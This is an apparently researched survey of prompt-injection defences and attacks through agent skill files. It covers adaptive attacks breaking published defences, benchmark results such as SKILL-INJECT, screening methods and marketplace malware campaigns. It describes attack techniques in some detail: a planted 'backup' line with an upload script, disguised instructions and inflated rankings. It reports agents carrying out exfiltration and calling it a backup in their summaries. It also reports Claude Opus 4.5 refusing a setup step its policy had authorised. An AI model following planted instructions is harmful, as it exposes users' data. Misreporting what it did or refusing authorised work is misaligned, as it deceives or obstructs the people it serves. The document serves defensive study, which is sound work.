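In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. They used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and for each defence they chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

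Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output from the model. The table gives the highest success rate that Nasr and colleagues report for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell sources apart | Above 95% |
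| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the external text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt found by automated optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate instruction and data fields | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers to the real instruction | 96% |
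| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95%, or 76% without knowledge of the defence |

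The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching using AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Meta SecAlign's rate rose from the reported 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks overstate a defence's safety, partly because real attackers can drop the attacks that fail. Researchers also tend to collect attacks that worked on earlier models, and a defence's developers may have trained on similar examples.

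Nasr and colleagues had seen the same problem with image classifiers. Defences that trained models on precomputed attacks failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Most of the texts that succeeded against the models trained to resist injection imitated system-level messages in ordinary prose. Removing reserved tokens does not prevent this. Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look harmful out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a good deal of legitimate text.

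Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a chosen phrase, which is much less serious than stealing a file. They also describe Spotlighting as a delimiter method, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the 95% figure may not apply to datamarking or encoding. Those versions would probably do badly too, given how the other trained and prompted defences did, but this study doesn't settle the question.

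Human attackers did at least as well as automated search. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. In a subset of scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare the two, automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of motivated people, so it is a poor guide to how an average attacker would do. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

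### Results for recent models

Developers have since built automated attackers into their training. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to write injections and trains its other models to resist them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in one indirect-injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Humans had done better than software in the study by Nasr and colleagues. That study used a different test, but the change suggests that strong attacks no longer require many skilled people.

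Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection test results in their system cards, and Gray Swan, a security company, supplies one of the tests they use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported how the attack success rate on two Claude models rose with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered a later Claude model, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covered OpenAI's previous generation. In the table, "safeguards" are protections the company adds around the model.

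| Model | Setting | Conditions | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 attempts, without and with safeguards | 78.6% and 57.1% | VentureBeat |
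| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, extended thinking | Per attempt, without and with safeguards | 31.5% and 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | Per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | Per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
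| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan test | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have improved quickly. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the companies, since the sets of attacks and the safeguards may differ. The setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but in the graphical interface it failed most of the time when attackers had enough attempts.

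OpenAI's own test probably overstates how well GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection, because the company uses GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it. The Gray Swan result is better evidence of how the model handles attacks from other sources. A company's chance of suffering a breach also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can do, so neither figure measures that chance. TechRepublic likewise notes that the GPT-5.6 results are not breach probabilities.

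Even with no failures in 129 browser scenarios, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets. In practice they are not, and attackers look for situations that the testers missed. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

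Progress can also be uneven within one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model became better at resisting injections in web pages and tools but worse at resisting them in text that users paste. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

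Pasted text is hard to rank by role. The runtime correctly labels the whole message as the user's, but someone else may have written most of it. Unless the application marks the pasted part separately, the model has to infer from the wording which parts carry the user's authority.

Evidence from outside the laboratories is also encouraging. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by sending it email. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt told it not to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. Willison, who had long doubted that training could fix the problem, concluded that the laboratories' efforts appear to make these attacks much harder. However, the challenge tested only one agent with one secret to protect, and the same model did badly in the graphical interface.

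### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker needs only one success and often loses almost nothing by failing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

By the same formula, an attacker would need about 18 independent attempts for an even chance of success at GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77%, and about 330 at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%. This is a large improvement against someone who types each attempt by hand, but a much smaller one against a program that sends hundreds.

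Real attempts are not independent, however. Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% for a single attempt would imply about 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks have a 2% success rate per attempt in half of all scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeed only about 43% of the time. When scenarios vary like this and the attacker learns nothing from failure, the simple formula overestimates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, as the adaptive attacks on the 12 defences did.

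An attacker can also try an injection once on many agents instead of many times on one. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned web page and 1% of them follow its instructions, the attacker controls about 100 agents. Limiting repeated attempts against each user would not help, because each user faces only one attempt.

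## Skill files as instructions from strangers

Developers built the defences described so far for text that an agent should read but not obey, such as a web page or an email. A downloaded skill is different, because the user installed it so that the agent would follow its instructions.

### Why finding an instruction proves little

In October 2025, about a week after Anthropic introduced skills, Schmotz and colleagues argued that any defence based on detecting instructions in data is "by definition, not valid" for them. Spelled out, with a last step that the SKILL-INJECT benchmark later made explicit, the argument goes like this:

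1. Separate fields, spotlighting and many injection detectors treat some text as data, and train or tell the model to ignore instructions in that text, or flag them.
2. An agent normally takes every line of a skill as an instruction, because instructing the agent is what a skill is for.
3. Finding an instruction in a skill is therefore no evidence of an attack. A detector that looks for instructions would flag every skill, and a model trained to ignore them would get no use out of any.
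4. A planted line differs from a legitimate one in whether somebody with authority over the agent wants it carried out.

The first two premises are a little too strong. The instruction hierarchy compares a low-ranked instruction with the goals of higher-ranked ones, so it doesn't need a clean split between instructions and data. A skill folder can also hold templates and reference tables, which an agent could treat as data, but an attacker can put the planted line among the instructions instead.

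The third step also needs a limit. The mere presence of an instruction isn't evidence of an attack, but its content may be strong evidence. No skill for editing slides needs to encrypt the user's documents, and a model can recognise that without any information about the user's employer. The argument is much stronger for instructions that a legitimate skill might contain. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that malicious text in a skill may look like ordinary documentation. Unlike conventional malware, this text does harm when the agent follows it, without the operating system ever executing it.

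Schmotz and colleagues demonstrated this with Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint files. They added a line asking for a backup after each edit, along with a script that uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it requested permission to run Python commands, and they chose to allow this without being asked again. The upload then ran without another prompt, and Claude's closing summary described it as a backup. On Claude's web interface, network restrictions blocked the upload, so the researchers got Claude to give the user a link that would leak a password from the slides if opened.

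The test covered only one skill and gave no success rate. Still, a backup was a good choice, because many legitimate skills might include the same instruction.

### Ranking a skill below its user

One option is to give skills limited authority. The runtime could rank a skill's instructions below the user's, and the model could follow only those that serve the user's request and fit the skill's stated purpose. For example, the model would follow a slide-making skill's instruction to match fonts but ignore one to email everyone in the address book.

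Checking a skill's instructions against its stated purpose would stop some attacks, and it is roughly what a sensible person would do with a manual from an unknown source. But the stated purpose is usually only a sentence or two. The PowerPoint skill's description covers creating, editing and analysing presentations, but the skill runs to about 253,000 characters, and the description doesn't mention most of its instructions. A model that followed only the instructions mentioned there would have to ignore most of the skill, while one that allowed anything a presentation tool might reasonably do would allow the backup. The skill's author also writes the description, so an attacker can often widen the stated purpose to suit the attack.

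A longer description would help with some of this, but it can't supply facts about the organisation. Suppose two firms install the same skill, with an instruction to back up each edited file to a particular server. The instruction is correct at the first firm, which owns the server and requires backups, but following it at the second, which has never heard of the server, would be theft.

A screener that reads only the skill has to give both firms the same verdict, so it must be wrong for one of them. If 30% of the firms that install the skill have authorised the backup, always approving it is wrong for 70% of them and always rejecting it is wrong for 30%. A better model reading the same text can't get below 30%. The user's request rarely helps, because someone who wants a slide changed doesn't mention backup policy. The agent could ask, but that leaves the decision to a user who may not know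 who owns the server either.

### The SKILL-INJECT benchmark

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues released SKILL-INJECT in February 2026 to measure how agents handle such cases. It has 23 skills and 202 test cases, each pairing a planted instruction with an ordinary task, such as editing a document. The researchers ran models from 2025 in their makers' own coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI), with each run in an isolated container. A separate model then read the agent's output, its files and a log of its shell commands, and judged whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the planted instruction.

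The obvious injections are instructions to delete the user's files, encrypt them for ransom, run a program from an unknown server or send phishing emails to the user's contacts. An agent should refuse these whatever its organisation's policy. The other 48 injections, like the backup, depend on context. They appear in 139 of the pairs.

The researchers tested the context-dependent injections with no policy, with a policy authorising the planted action, and with one forbidding it. They put the policy at the highest level of authority they could reach in each product, which was the system prompt for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and AGENTS.md for Codex.

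With no policy, agents carried out 41% to 79% of the context-dependent injections, depending on the model. The success rate of obvious injections in a single run ranged from 35.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Changing the user's task made little difference, but moving an injected line within the file could change the result, so an attacker could benefit from trying several positions.

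The 41–79% range comes from the paper's main text and may be too high. A detailed table in one version of the paper gives lower rates for the same condition, from 8.6% to 67.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text gives 52% and the table gives 32.4%. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues reran the 139 pairs on Sonnet 4.5 for *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) and found that the model attempted the planted action in 36.0% of them, which is much closer to the table's figure. Either way, the rate is high for an attack that requires adding a sentence to a text file.

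### What a policy changes

The table below gives those lower figures as the share of context-dependent injections that the agent carried out. The last column is the rate under a permitting policy minus the rate under a forbidding one.

| Model | No policy | Policy permits | Policy forbids | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
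| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 |

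An agent that followed the policy perfectly would score 100% when the policy permits the action and 0% when it forbids it, a difference of 100 points. The difference was less than 30 points for every model tested. Forbidding the action lowered GPT-5.2's score from 30.2% to 6.5% but had much less effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with the prohibition than with no policy.

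Claude Opus 4.5 had low attack success rates, but it carried out fewer planted instructions when the policy permitted them than when the policy forbade them. In one run, Opus set up a code repository as the user had asked but refused a setup step that the policy had authorised. It described both the step and the policy as malicious content made to look authoritative. The researchers suspect that a policy approving exactly what the skill instructed made the model more suspicious. That suspicion has some basis, because an attacker might well plant a fake authorisation next to a fake instruction. The model had no way to check whether the authorisation was real, so the organisation could no longer authorise the action in words.

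Fujinuma and colleagues tried two stronger kinds of warning on Sonnet 4.5. A general security policy with 48 rules, covering every type of attack in the benchmark, reduced the rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. They then used the system prompt to forbid the exact planted action, which no real defender would know, and the model still attempted it in 23.0% of cases. The system prompt and the skill are both behavioural instructions, and the model has to choose between them.

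### Scripts and descriptions

SKILL-INJECT found that planted instructions succeeded more often when they told the agent to run an accompanying script than when they were written out in SKILL.md. This was true for both obvious and context-dependent injections. In many cases, the script attacks succeeded because the model ran the script without reading it.

Controlling the description also helps the attacker. The October 2025 demonstration found no difference between planting an instruction in the description and planting it in the body. SKILL-INJECT tested adding a sentence to the description when the body already contained a planted one, and found that this raised the success rate even when the policy forbade the action. The researchers suggest that the description, which the model sees before the user's task, makes the planted step look like an expected part of the skill.

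The direction of both effects is consistent, but their size is uncertain because the tables and text of an earlier version of the paper give different figures. In the tables, scripts add 18 points for context-dependent injections and 9 for obvious ones, but the text gives an average of more than 30. For descriptions, the average increase is 14.1 points in the table and 10.6 in the text.

### Asking a model to screen the skill

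If the working agent is bad at noticing planted instructions, another model could check the skill before it is used. SKILL-INJECT tested this by giving several models a skill and its scripts and asking whether they would recommend using it, yes or no. It tested each skill clean, with an injection, and with an injection that a stated policy authorised. The table shows how often each model said no, which is the right answer only in the middle column.

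| Judge | Clean skills rejected | Injected skills rejected | Authorised skills rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8% | 89.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9% | 83.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1.5% | 64.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.9% | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 89.7% | 36.8% |

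The judges caught most of the injections without rejecting many clean skills. This is better than one might expect from the argument about instructions. Planted lines in the benchmark often stand out from the surrounding text, and a model asked to look for problems can find them.

The judges did poorly on the last column. Opus and Sonnet rejected every skill whose unusual step the organisation had approved. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini accepted authorised actions most often, but it also approved more than a third of the injected skills that had no authorisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the two kinds of injected skill combined, but it rejected more clean skills than any other judge. The judges seem to have flagged steps that looked suspicious. That is a useful signal, but an organisation whose legitimate procedures look suspicious would regularly have to overrule its screener.

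When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most rejected skills are clean. Suppose 1 in 100 skills contains an injection and a judge performs as Opus did, rejecting 95.6% of the injected skills and 2.9% of the clean ones. Only about a quarter of the skills it rejects would be malicious, and somebody would have to review the rest.

Other tests of screening had similar results. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 matched harmless ones. Scanners that analyse files without a language model caught only 21% to 35% of its prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while model-based detectors caught up to 98%. But Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, found that two scanners combining fixed checks with a model still made many errors on 60 pairs of malicious and harmless skills. Cisco's scanner admitted 18.3% of the malicious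 skills and withheld 20.0% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's admitted only 1.7% of the malicious skills but withheld 53.3% of the harmless ones. The model in each scanner was given the user's task and what the agent was allowed to do, but it had to classify each skill before the agent had tried to do anything.

A screener can also edit a skill instead of rejecting it. Fujinuma and colleagues put what they call a guardian between the agent and its skills, using the same model for the guardian as for the agent. One version of the guardian rewrote every skill before the session started. The other answered the agent's requests for documentation during the session and left out anything it judged to be planted.

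| Agent's model | No guardian | Guardian during the session | Skills rewritten beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

These large reductions far exceed what the warnings achieved with the same model. Sonnet seems to have been much better at spotting a planted line when it had no other task than when it was also making a presentation. Rewriting had a modest effect on task completion. Sonnet's completion rate rose slightly, while the other two models' rates fell by between four and seven points. Rewriting also removed legitimate material from complicated skills, and the PowerPoint skill lost about half its content.

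The guardian was less reliable against reworded attacks. On 43 pairs chosen because rewording worked well on them, the combined success rate of the original and reworded attacks was 81.4% without a guardian, 39.5% with the version that rewrote skills, and 18.6% with the version that worked during the session. Both versions had held the rate to 9.3% for the original wording alone. The October 2025 paper had already warned that an attacker can target a model used as a scanner just as they can target the agent.

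The guardian also has no information about what the organisation permits. It reads each file without access to the user's task or the agent's plan. Fujinuma and colleagues scored every planted instruction as an attack, so their results can't show how often the guardian would remove a backup step that the organisation requires. It could do so often, given how the judges in SKILL-INJECT treated authorised steps.

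### Results on current models

SKILL-INJECT tested models that are now about a year old, and the laboratories have since made large gains against injections in web pages and tool results. The few newer results for skills are less encouraging, although none repeats the original test exactly.

In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, a pairing they chose because it had shown strong defensive behaviour. Their attack, modelled on SKILL-INJECT's, combined a planted instruction, a script and a changed description. They ran it twice per case, across 25 tasks and five kinds of harm, and it took effect at least once in 44.7% of cases. If the two runs were independent, that would be about 26% per run. Claude read the added code in roughly half of the runs and expressed suspicion about as often.

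A more elaborate attack that the researchers designed took effect in 71.8% of the same cases, and Claude voiced suspicion in only 6% of runs. The attack also worked on agents running Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model, in 71% to 96% of cases on SKILL-INJECT's tasks. Sonnet 5.5 completed the user's task at least once in nearly every case, so a user who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing. The attacks in these tests harmed only dummy files and mock services.

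Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, disguised the planted instructions in the 139 context-dependent pairs so that nobody could read them at a glance. Across two versions of the attack, the success rate ranged from zero to 29.5% on two GPT-6 models and two Claude 5.5 models, and from 4.3% to 47.5% on four smaller models with downloadable weights. These rates aren't comparable with those for plain injections, because the agent first had to recover the hidden text. The researchers had also shortened the skills. With the original files, one version of the attack succeeded at most 8.6% of the time on the four smaller models.

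Their study is more useful for what it shows about how models act after decoding an instruction. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B recovered the complete instruction in 78.4% of cases in one version but carried it out in only 5.8%. In some runs of the other version, it identified the partly recovered text as an injection and stopped. GPT-6 Sol recovered the instruction in 94.2% of cases in that version and carried it out in 29.5%. The models differed greatly in whether they treated decoded text from a stranger's file as a command, and this had little to do with how well they could decode it.

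An attacker who can't steal a file may still be able to stop the user's task by triggering a refusal. In one version of the test, Claude's service returned a refusal error in 41 of Sonnet 5.5's 139 runs, ending them before the agent had finished the task.

Most of these rates are well above the near-zero rates of the newest models on some web-page tests, although Claude Haiku 5.5 carried out almost none of the disguised instructions. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and several of the models here are the cheaper ones in their families. But the gap is what one would expect if training mainly teaches a model to distrust instructions that appear where none belong.

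### Authorisation that takes account of context

SKILL-INJECT concludes that the main failure is that agents have no explicit notion of context and authorisation for a skill's instructions. It argues that larger models and simple filters won't fix this. It recommends treating skill files as untrusted by default, giving each skill only the access it needs, and requiring context-aware authorisation for actions with effects outside the agent's own workspace.

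The last of these is the hardest to build, and Gao and colleagues have a working version for one kind of action, sending data over the network. Their example is a skill that drafts a report and emails it to a client. A malicious copy also emails the client a file of passwords. A list of approved addresses would allow both emails because they go to the same address. To block only the second, someone has to specify what this task is supposed to send.

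In their system, the organisation or user specifies before the run who should receive the result, how to check that the file is of the right kind, and how much the agent may send in total. A model reads the skill and proposes a set of conditions, called a ticket. Ordinary program code verifies that the ticket grants nothing beyond what the agent was already allowed, then freezes it. From then on, a runtime gate checks the recipient, content and amount of every outgoing transmission. No model takes part in that decision, so a planted instruction can still fool the agent but can't change how the gate applies its checks.

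Gao and colleagues tested this with attacks from published collections, including SKILL-INJECT. Without a gate, the agent sent something it shouldn't have in 27.5% of runs with a malicious skill. A fixed list of approved destinations reduced this to 15.8%. The gate with tickets reduced it to zero and blocked none of the harmless skills' legitimate deliveries.

The attacks came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to defeat tickets. The gate also monitors only network traffic, so it would not detect a skill that deleted files or changed a figure in the report. Finally, the method depends on specifying in advance what a task should send, to whom and how much. This is easy enough for a report to one client, but would be much harder for a request to fix whatever is wrong with a website, where the user may not know what the agent will need to do until it has started.

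## Approval at installation and behaviour at run time

Most checks on a skill happen before it runs. A marketplace may scan the files and a user may read them, but after installation the agent can load the skill in any later session. By then, the skill's files, the packages its scripts use and the web pages it refers to may have changed.

### The consent gap

Li and colleagues describe the problem with two sets. A is the set of all actions available to the agent, such as writing files, sending data over the network and starting programs. D is the smaller set of actions that a skill declares in its description and optional frontmatter fields. The user decides whether to install the skill based on D and whatever they read of the files, but the skill's text can direct the agent to do anything in A, in every later session. The user never agreed to the actions that are in A but not in D, written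 A \ D. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap.

For a skill that makes GIFs, D might contain reading a video and writing an image file. If the agent runs with the user's full access rights, A also contains encrypting the user's documents. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this with a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, but the agent saw only the script's harmless output. The skill's modest stated purpose made it easier to trust but did not limit what it could do.

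The approval also carries over to new sessions without the user being asked again, and it covers deleting a folder as well as reading one. Li and colleagues add that it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content, so it still applies if someone later changes the instructions.

This describes the specification more accurately than it describes some products. Claude Code's deny rules and sandbox make A smaller, and its permission prompts let the user approve or reject some individual actions. The gap is widest when an agent has full access and the user has turned the prompts off. D is also too vague for software to compute A \ D and block it, because a short description leaves much unstated.

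Plugins can widen the gap between what a user approves and what runs because they bundle several components. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts an MCP server. The user approved the installation but none of these steps.

Logging what the agent does after installation may not reveal a problem. In February 2026, according to Li and colleagues, the security company Mitiga published a supposed testing tool on skills.sh that copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server. The copying took four user interactions and left the audit log empty. Even a full log might not have helped much, because testing tools normally read code and may use the network. To recognise the theft, someone would need to know what this tool was supposed to read and send.

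### What scanners examine

Scanning is meant to find bad skills before anyone installs them. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) describes the security company Snyk's scanner, which combines fixed rules with several model judges. Fixed rules are good at finding patterns, such as a password written into a file. A model judge can assess whether an instruction in the skill's text falls outside the skill's stated purpose.

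The researchers scanned every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh in early 2026. They treat critical findings as signs of an active attack. High and medium findings indicate exposure to risk, which is common in legitimate skills. The table's last column covers 76 skills they confirmed by hand as malicious.

| Finding | Severity | skills.sh top 100 | ClawHub | Confirmed malicious |
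|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Unsafe handling of credentials | High | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Secrets written into the skill | High | 0% | 0.7% | 32% |
| Exposure to third-party content | Medium | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Unverifiable dependencies | Medium | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |
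| Direct access to money | Medium | 2% | 8.7% | 10% |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 3% | 7.6% | 39.5% |

The researchers found the malicious skills by checking ones that the scanner had flagged, so the set couldn't include any that the scanner missed. The two 100% figures therefore show what detectable malicious skills have in common. They don't measure the scanner's detection rate or indicate how many malicious skills it missed.

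Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that when an attack combines prompt injection with malicious code, the planted text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would probably reject, and the code then does things that text alone could not. A scanner that examines only code or only prose would miss part of such an attack.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, such as an exposed password or a dependence on web pages that strangers can edit. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. The two differ greatly in how common they are, so it matters which one a study counted and how many skills it examined.

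SafeDep cites one of the larger studies, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a later study that looked for confirmed malicious skills. The percentages for confirmed malicious skills below are calculated from the reported counts.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild*, cited by SafeDep | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
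| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical finding | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Later study, described by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | Confirmed malicious | About 0.16% |

According to SafeDep, the study that produced the 26.1% figure analysed 31,132 skills. Li and colleagues describe it as a scan of 42,447, but SafeDep says that is the number the researchers collected from two marketplaces. The percentage therefore represents about 8,100 skills. It covers 14 vulnerability patterns, including prompt injection and risky dependencies, and does not mean that a quarter of all skills are attacks.

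Snyk's denominator of 3,984 skills is also slightly unclear. The researchers say in one place that the skills came from both marketplaces, and in another that they were every skill ever hosted on ClawHub up to 3 February 2026. This hardly affects the results, because the researchers sampled only 100 skills from skills.sh.

Of the 534 skills with a critical finding, the researchers confirmed 76 as malicious, or about one in seven. The rest may include false alarms, code that is dangerous but not malicious, and unconfirmed malware. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. That would be a sensible filter, but it would take a lot of work. New uploads had reached several hundred a day by early February. At 500 a day and the same rate of critical findings, reviewers would have about 67 skills to examine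 daily.

The lower share in the later study isn't good evidence that marketplaces became safer. Snyk examined ClawHub during a large attack campaign, and studies may use different standards for confirming that a skill is malicious. Trent also reports that one attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills in the later study, so a single prolific publisher can greatly change the total.

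### Campaigns on public marketplaces

The campaign on ClawHub became known as ClawHavoc. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi began auditing the marketplace in late January 2026 and disclosed the attack on 1 February. By 5 February, another company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. The skills installed programs that stole API keys, saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

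Antiy's total of 1,184 is hard to reconcile with the 76 skills Snyk confirmed. If ClawHub had hosted only 3,984 skills by 3 February, Antiy's total would be about 30% of them. Some of the difference probably comes from method. At Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues checked skills by hand, worked from a scraped copy of the registry and acknowledge that their total is an undercount. Attributing skills to publisher accounts may produce a larger number, and the two companies may not have counted repeated uploads in the same way. The campaign was clearly large, but neither figure reliably measures its size.

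Attackers also manipulated the signals users rely on to choose a skill. Li and colleagues report that automated accounts inflated download counts and ratings, and that one ClawHavoc skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. Snyk's clean results for the most-used skills on skills.sh are therefore less reassuring. Those skills were probably better than average in early 2026, but popularity did not remain a reliable guide.

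In July 2026, a malicious skill on skills.sh was installed more than 1.7 million times, according to figures from the security company Zenity cited by Li and colleagues. It collected cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets from developers' computers and the servers that automatically build and test software. The campaign also used a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code.

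The number of people who lost credentials could be much smaller than the 1.7 million installations. Li and colleagues classify the campaign as using ranking manipulation, so some installations may have been fake. Automated build servers may also install the same skill repeatedly. However, access to even a few build servers can expose a whole company.

### Content that changes after review

ClawHavoc's skills were already malicious when published, so a good enough scanner could in principle have caught them. In June 2026, the security company AIR ran a test with a skill that contained nothing malicious for a scanner to find. AIR submitted the skill, which was for designing a brand's web page, to a community repository, where it passed review. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers.

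Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the test using public GitHub records. The skill contained no malicious code. It directed the agent to an outside page for instructions on setting up a design tool, which would have been reasonable advice in an honest skill. But the page's address belonged to AIR, not to the company that makes the tool, and a reviewer who didn't know the real address was unlikely to notice.

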